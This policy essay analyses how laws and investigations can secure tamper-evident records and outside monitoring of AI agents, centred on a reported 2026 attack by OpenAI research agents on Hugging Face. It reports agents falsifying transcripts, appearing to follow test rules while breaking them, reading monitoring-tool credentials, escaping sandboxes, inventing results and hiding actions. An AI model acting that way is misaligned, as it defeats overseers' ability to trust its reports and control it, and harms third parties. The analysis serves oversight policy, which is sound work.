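Penalties can rise only so far, so enforcement depends on raising *p*, which requires records. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on record-keeping. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale and let its users watch how it operates (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

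None of these three duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (EU AI Act, *Article 12*).

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) describes the article's aims as detecting risks early and ensuring accountability. Until a provider has told the authorities about an incident, it may not alter the system in a way that might obscure the cause. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of chapter III, which do not contain Article 73. But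 those sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 can have little practical effect before December 2027.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules that have applied since August 2025. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office's full enforcement powers were still due to begin on 2 August 2026, despite the delay for high-risk systems.

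Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so the exemption would probably have covered their activity. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use, for example to choose whom to hire, must still follow the Act.

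The Act also does not require logs that the company cannot change. Articles 12 and 19 do not mention hashes, outside witnesses or copies held by someone else, which are the methods that make tampering detectable. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, an essay on a European Commission forum, argues that an outsider who receives a log has to ask, "can I believe this one without believing you". A company could comply fully with Article 12 and still hand over records that outsiders cannot verify without trusting the company.

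Even an accurate log may omit what investigators need. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs usually cover inputs, outputs and tool calls, whereas many failures arise when people delegate or supervise badly. For example, a complete log of the agents' commands would not explain why OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that a suspicious test did not need to stop.

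### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also publish a safety framework, and Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes that they are not allowed to lie about whether they comply with it.

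Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the law's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophic risk.

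The statute also includes a fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and in doing so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could point out that some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not the company. The law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report that hundreds of agents broke into another company, which seems a serious gap.

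SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but its penalties are small for companies of that size, at up to $1 million per violation. At a *p* of 0.24, the maximum penalty deters violations that gain a developer up to $240,000, and at 0.03 only up to $30,000. The publicity from a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would probably worry these developers more than the fine.

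The law's supporters see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. The paper acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. At present, the state receives a quarterly summary of a company's conclusions about its internal models, but not the transcripts it would need to check them.

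New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final form resembles California's SB 53, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the fine rises to $3 million for repeated violations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws share a core requirement with international rules, that developers write and publish a safety framework. Neither California nor New York requires developers to keep tamper-evident transcripts.

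### The federal bills

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. An executive order in June set up federal reviews of new frontier models, which Roll Call (2026) describes as voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that companies decide how far voluntary access extends. They asked for mandatory, independent audits that also cover models used inside a company.

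Three bills would partly achieve this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

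The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with both Republican and Democratic sponsors. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in those 18 months.

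Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would test models in the government's place. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask developers how much of their research AI does without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

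| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Records that the company cannot alter | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Not required | Covered if the company puts the system to a high-risk use; research and testing exempt |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Not required | Mostly exempt before release |
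| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required | Quarterly risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Not required | Largely as in California |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None announced | Government tests before internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | None announced | Main control is approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | None announced | Outside evaluation, without binding federal standards |

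Embedded evaluators could partly make up for the missing record-keeping rules, because they could copy transcripts before anyone had a reason to change them. But an evaluator who reads logs on the company's system still has to trust that neither the company nor an agent with control of that system has altered them.

### Penalties for destroying evidence

General laws against destroying evidence fill some of the gap. Under US federal law, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. In civil cases, if a party lost electronic records and intended to keep them from the other side, a federal court can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to that party.

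Both rules depend on a person's intent, so they work poorly when an AI agent deletes records without being told to. In that case there may be no one who committed the crime, although the owner could still be liable for careless supervision. A company can also lawfully delete old transcripts on a fixed schedule until it has reason to expect an investigation or a lawsuit.

The penalty for erasing records also has to be large enough to cancel out what a company saves by erasing them. Suppose a company faces a $10 million fine, and its chance of being fined is 24% with its records intact and 3% without them. Erasing the records lowers the expected fine from $2.4 million to $300,000, saving $2.1 million. If investigators could prove the erasure only 20% of the time, the penalty for it would have to be at least $10.5 million, more than the fine for the original offence. If a tamper-evident log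 raised that chance to 90%, a penalty of about $2.3 million would be enough.

Under the EU AI Act, a company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaking most of the Act's rules, but only up to 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities misleading information. A company that expects to escape detection may therefore find it cheaper to mislead them, although national laws on obstruction could add to the risk.

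### Six days at OpenAI

Records help a regulator only if somebody outside the company can examine them. In the most detailed example so far, Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. No law gave them access, so they negotiated it with OpenAI, which set the period they could study and agreed to seven questions.

The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the questions, on whether the test's design had contributed. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI had investigated or whether its planned remedies would work. The period they covered ended on 13 July, so they also left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own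 infrastructure.

Shortly before the agreement, METR proposed what a full investigation should include, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. The table compares the proposal with what the investigators got.

| METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, after an initial plan of two |
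| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that most of the agents used |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It used this right to withhold some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for their data analysis.

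The investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because most of the transcripts had gaps, the investigators could see only slightly over 90% of that activity. This is a good test for missing transcripts, because the two sets of records should match. But OpenAI supplied both sets, so the test could not rule out that someone had removed the same material from each. The investigators saw no sign of this.

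Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents made mistakes that took time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. However, they could not have finished in time without AI.

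Critics argued that an investigation is not independent by the standards of other industries if the company sets the questions and can redact the answers. In their view, the company got credit for openness without giving up control, and the investigators had reason to be polite because their future access depended on the company's goodwill. Some wanted a system like the one for air accidents, where investigators have a legal right to the evidence and publish their findings.

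Wijk and colleagues defended the arrangement. They valued being there while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI twice invited them back when their data proved inadequate, and they substantially revised their findings each time. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They called the exercise an excellent precedent for outside investigations.

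Both sides have a point. The report contains findings that embarrass OpenAI, including that many agents knew they had no permission, so the terms did not reduce it to publicity. But readers had to trust the investigators about the redactions, and the excluded questions were the ones a regulator would most need to answer before deciding whether the company could safely run such tests again. A company with something worse to hide could have refused to let investigators in.

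### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Companies had given METR access before the attack on Hugging Face. In May 2026, METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, which it describes as the first industry-wide assessment of misalignment risks in AI agents that companies use internally. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information, according to The Decoder. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, agents escaped from sandboxes or gained permissions they were not meant to have. In others, they invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

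A company that wrote its own public summary could leave out incidents like these without making a false statement. A regulator that received only the summary might then think the company's agents were safer, or its monitoring better, than they really were. This is a strong argument for a legal right to see the underlying evidence.

### Checks before release and continuous monitoring

Checking a model before release can prevent harm without anyone having to identify an offender afterwards. This works best when the public will use the model in roughly the way evaluators tested it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the most important requirements in a blueprint for federal regulation rely on evaluation and audit methods that do not exist yet. A licence based on immature tests could give false confidence, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during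 it than afterwards.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so a check at release would have come too late. In *Control Failure*, Dillingham argues that outside experts should monitor internal use continuously, because companies have their most capable and least restricted models before anything reaches the public. He criticises an earlier federal draft that required audits only twice a year.

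Another reason to inspect frequently is that companies delete records. If an auditor comes every six months and the company deletes ordinary transcripts after 30 days, the auditor would find full records of only about one in six incidents, those from the last month. Keeping transcripts for six months would solve that problem, but the auditor would still discover a five-day attack three months after it happened, on average.

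Continuous monitoring is expensive and intrusive. The outside investigators at OpenAI used $400,000 of computing to study roughly one week of one incident, and the same effort every week would cost about $21 million a year. Most weeks should need much less, and a large AI company could afford even the full amount. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a monitor who sees unreleased models learns information that competitors and foreign governments would pay for. Monitors who work in the same building for years may also adopt the company's point of view.

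The government has begun to push companies toward external audits without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that only legislation can require every company to have independent monitors.

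### Liability

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows more about its models than a regulator does. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under it, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses from OpenAI without proving that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it.

This removes the need to prove intent, but the victim must still identify the responsible company. Hugging Face detected the attack within days, but learned whose agents were responsible only when OpenAI contacted it. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts, or if a criminal had run an open-weight model on a hijacked server, there might have been nobody to sue. Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, unless the law requires insurance.

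The risk of legal claims may discourage companies from checking whether their AI systems have caused harm. By searching old records, OpenAI found many of the outside parties that its agents had affected, and each discovery could now lead to a claim. A law can reduce this problem by making the penalty much lower for incidents a company reports promptly than for those it conceals.

### AI agents that obey the law

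*Law-Following AI* suggests making agents refuse to commit crimes. Nobody has to detect, trace or prove a theft that an agent refuses to carry out. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and would require developers to design agents that respect those duties even when their principals order otherwise.

The proposal gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic rules on harming others, rather than requiring perfect obedience to every rule. It allows an agent to take some legal risk where the law is unclear. The case for the proposal is strongest for agents that work for governments, because legal immunity often protects the state and its officials from lawsuits. The article suggests that anyone who wants to use an agent in government should first have to show that it follows the law.

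*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that the legal half of the proposal is feasible. Spanish investment funds are not legal persons, but they can own separate assets and a court can fine them in their own name. A similar fund attached to an AI agent could compensate the agent's victims. This would at least give a court something to seize, though it would deter the agent only if the agent cared about losing it.

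She is much more doubtful about the technical half. An agent might show "performative compliance", obeying the law under evaluation and breaking it when supervision weakens. An agent that follows the letter of the law may also find a technically legal route to the same harm. To follow the spirit instead, it would have to judge what the law is for, which brings back the disputes about human values that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

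The Hugging Face incident supports her first objection. ExploitGym's instructions told the agents to use only the assigned vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents understood the rule and put enormous effort into appearing to have followed it. They broke the rules of a test rather than a statute, and they ran with fewer restrictions than the products customers use. Still, the case shows that an agent can understand a rule and treat it as an obstacle.

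Hernandez Delgado therefore wants to combine law-following design, tests for agents that change their behaviour, and monitoring after release. This seems right for hosted models. Neither design nor monitoring would stop a criminal who modifies an open-weight model on his own machine, so the law would still have to deter him as it deters other criminals.

### Protecting the regulator's own systems

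With more monitoring, regulators and auditors will hold more secrets. Copies of transcripts, reports of unpatched flaws and evaluations of unreleased models would be valuable to an intruder. Someone who could alter a regulator's files might also make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's monitoring tool in July 2026, so it is realistic to plan for attacks on the monitoring itself.

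A regulator can reduce the damage from a break-in by collecting less. It could hold only the hashes of most transcripts, as a witness to a tamper-evident log does, and ask for the contents when it investigates. An intruder would learn almost nothing from the hashes. The regulator would still need full copies of the most important transcripts, in case the company lost or destroyed its own.

Limits on AI development would also require equipment to verify them. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the computing and other resources used to develop them. To check such a limit, inspectors would need to know how many processors a company runs and what it uses them for. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, would require a plan with proposals for automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware.

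A meter that tracks computing use in a data centre is a computer in a building that the regulated company controls. The company could tamper with the meter or feed it false data, and so could an AI agent trying to get more computing power than its developer allowed. Inspectors could check the meter's readings against independent evidence, such as the site's electricity use, which would expose at least the large discrepancies.

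Several meters are safer than one only if they fail independently. If an intruder has a 20% chance of compromising each of three different devices, the chance of compromising all three is 0.8%. If the devices run the same software, a single zero-day could work on all of them, which would bring the chance back to 20%. Meters from different manufacturers cost more and are harder to maintain, and each one needs security patches for as long as it is in use.
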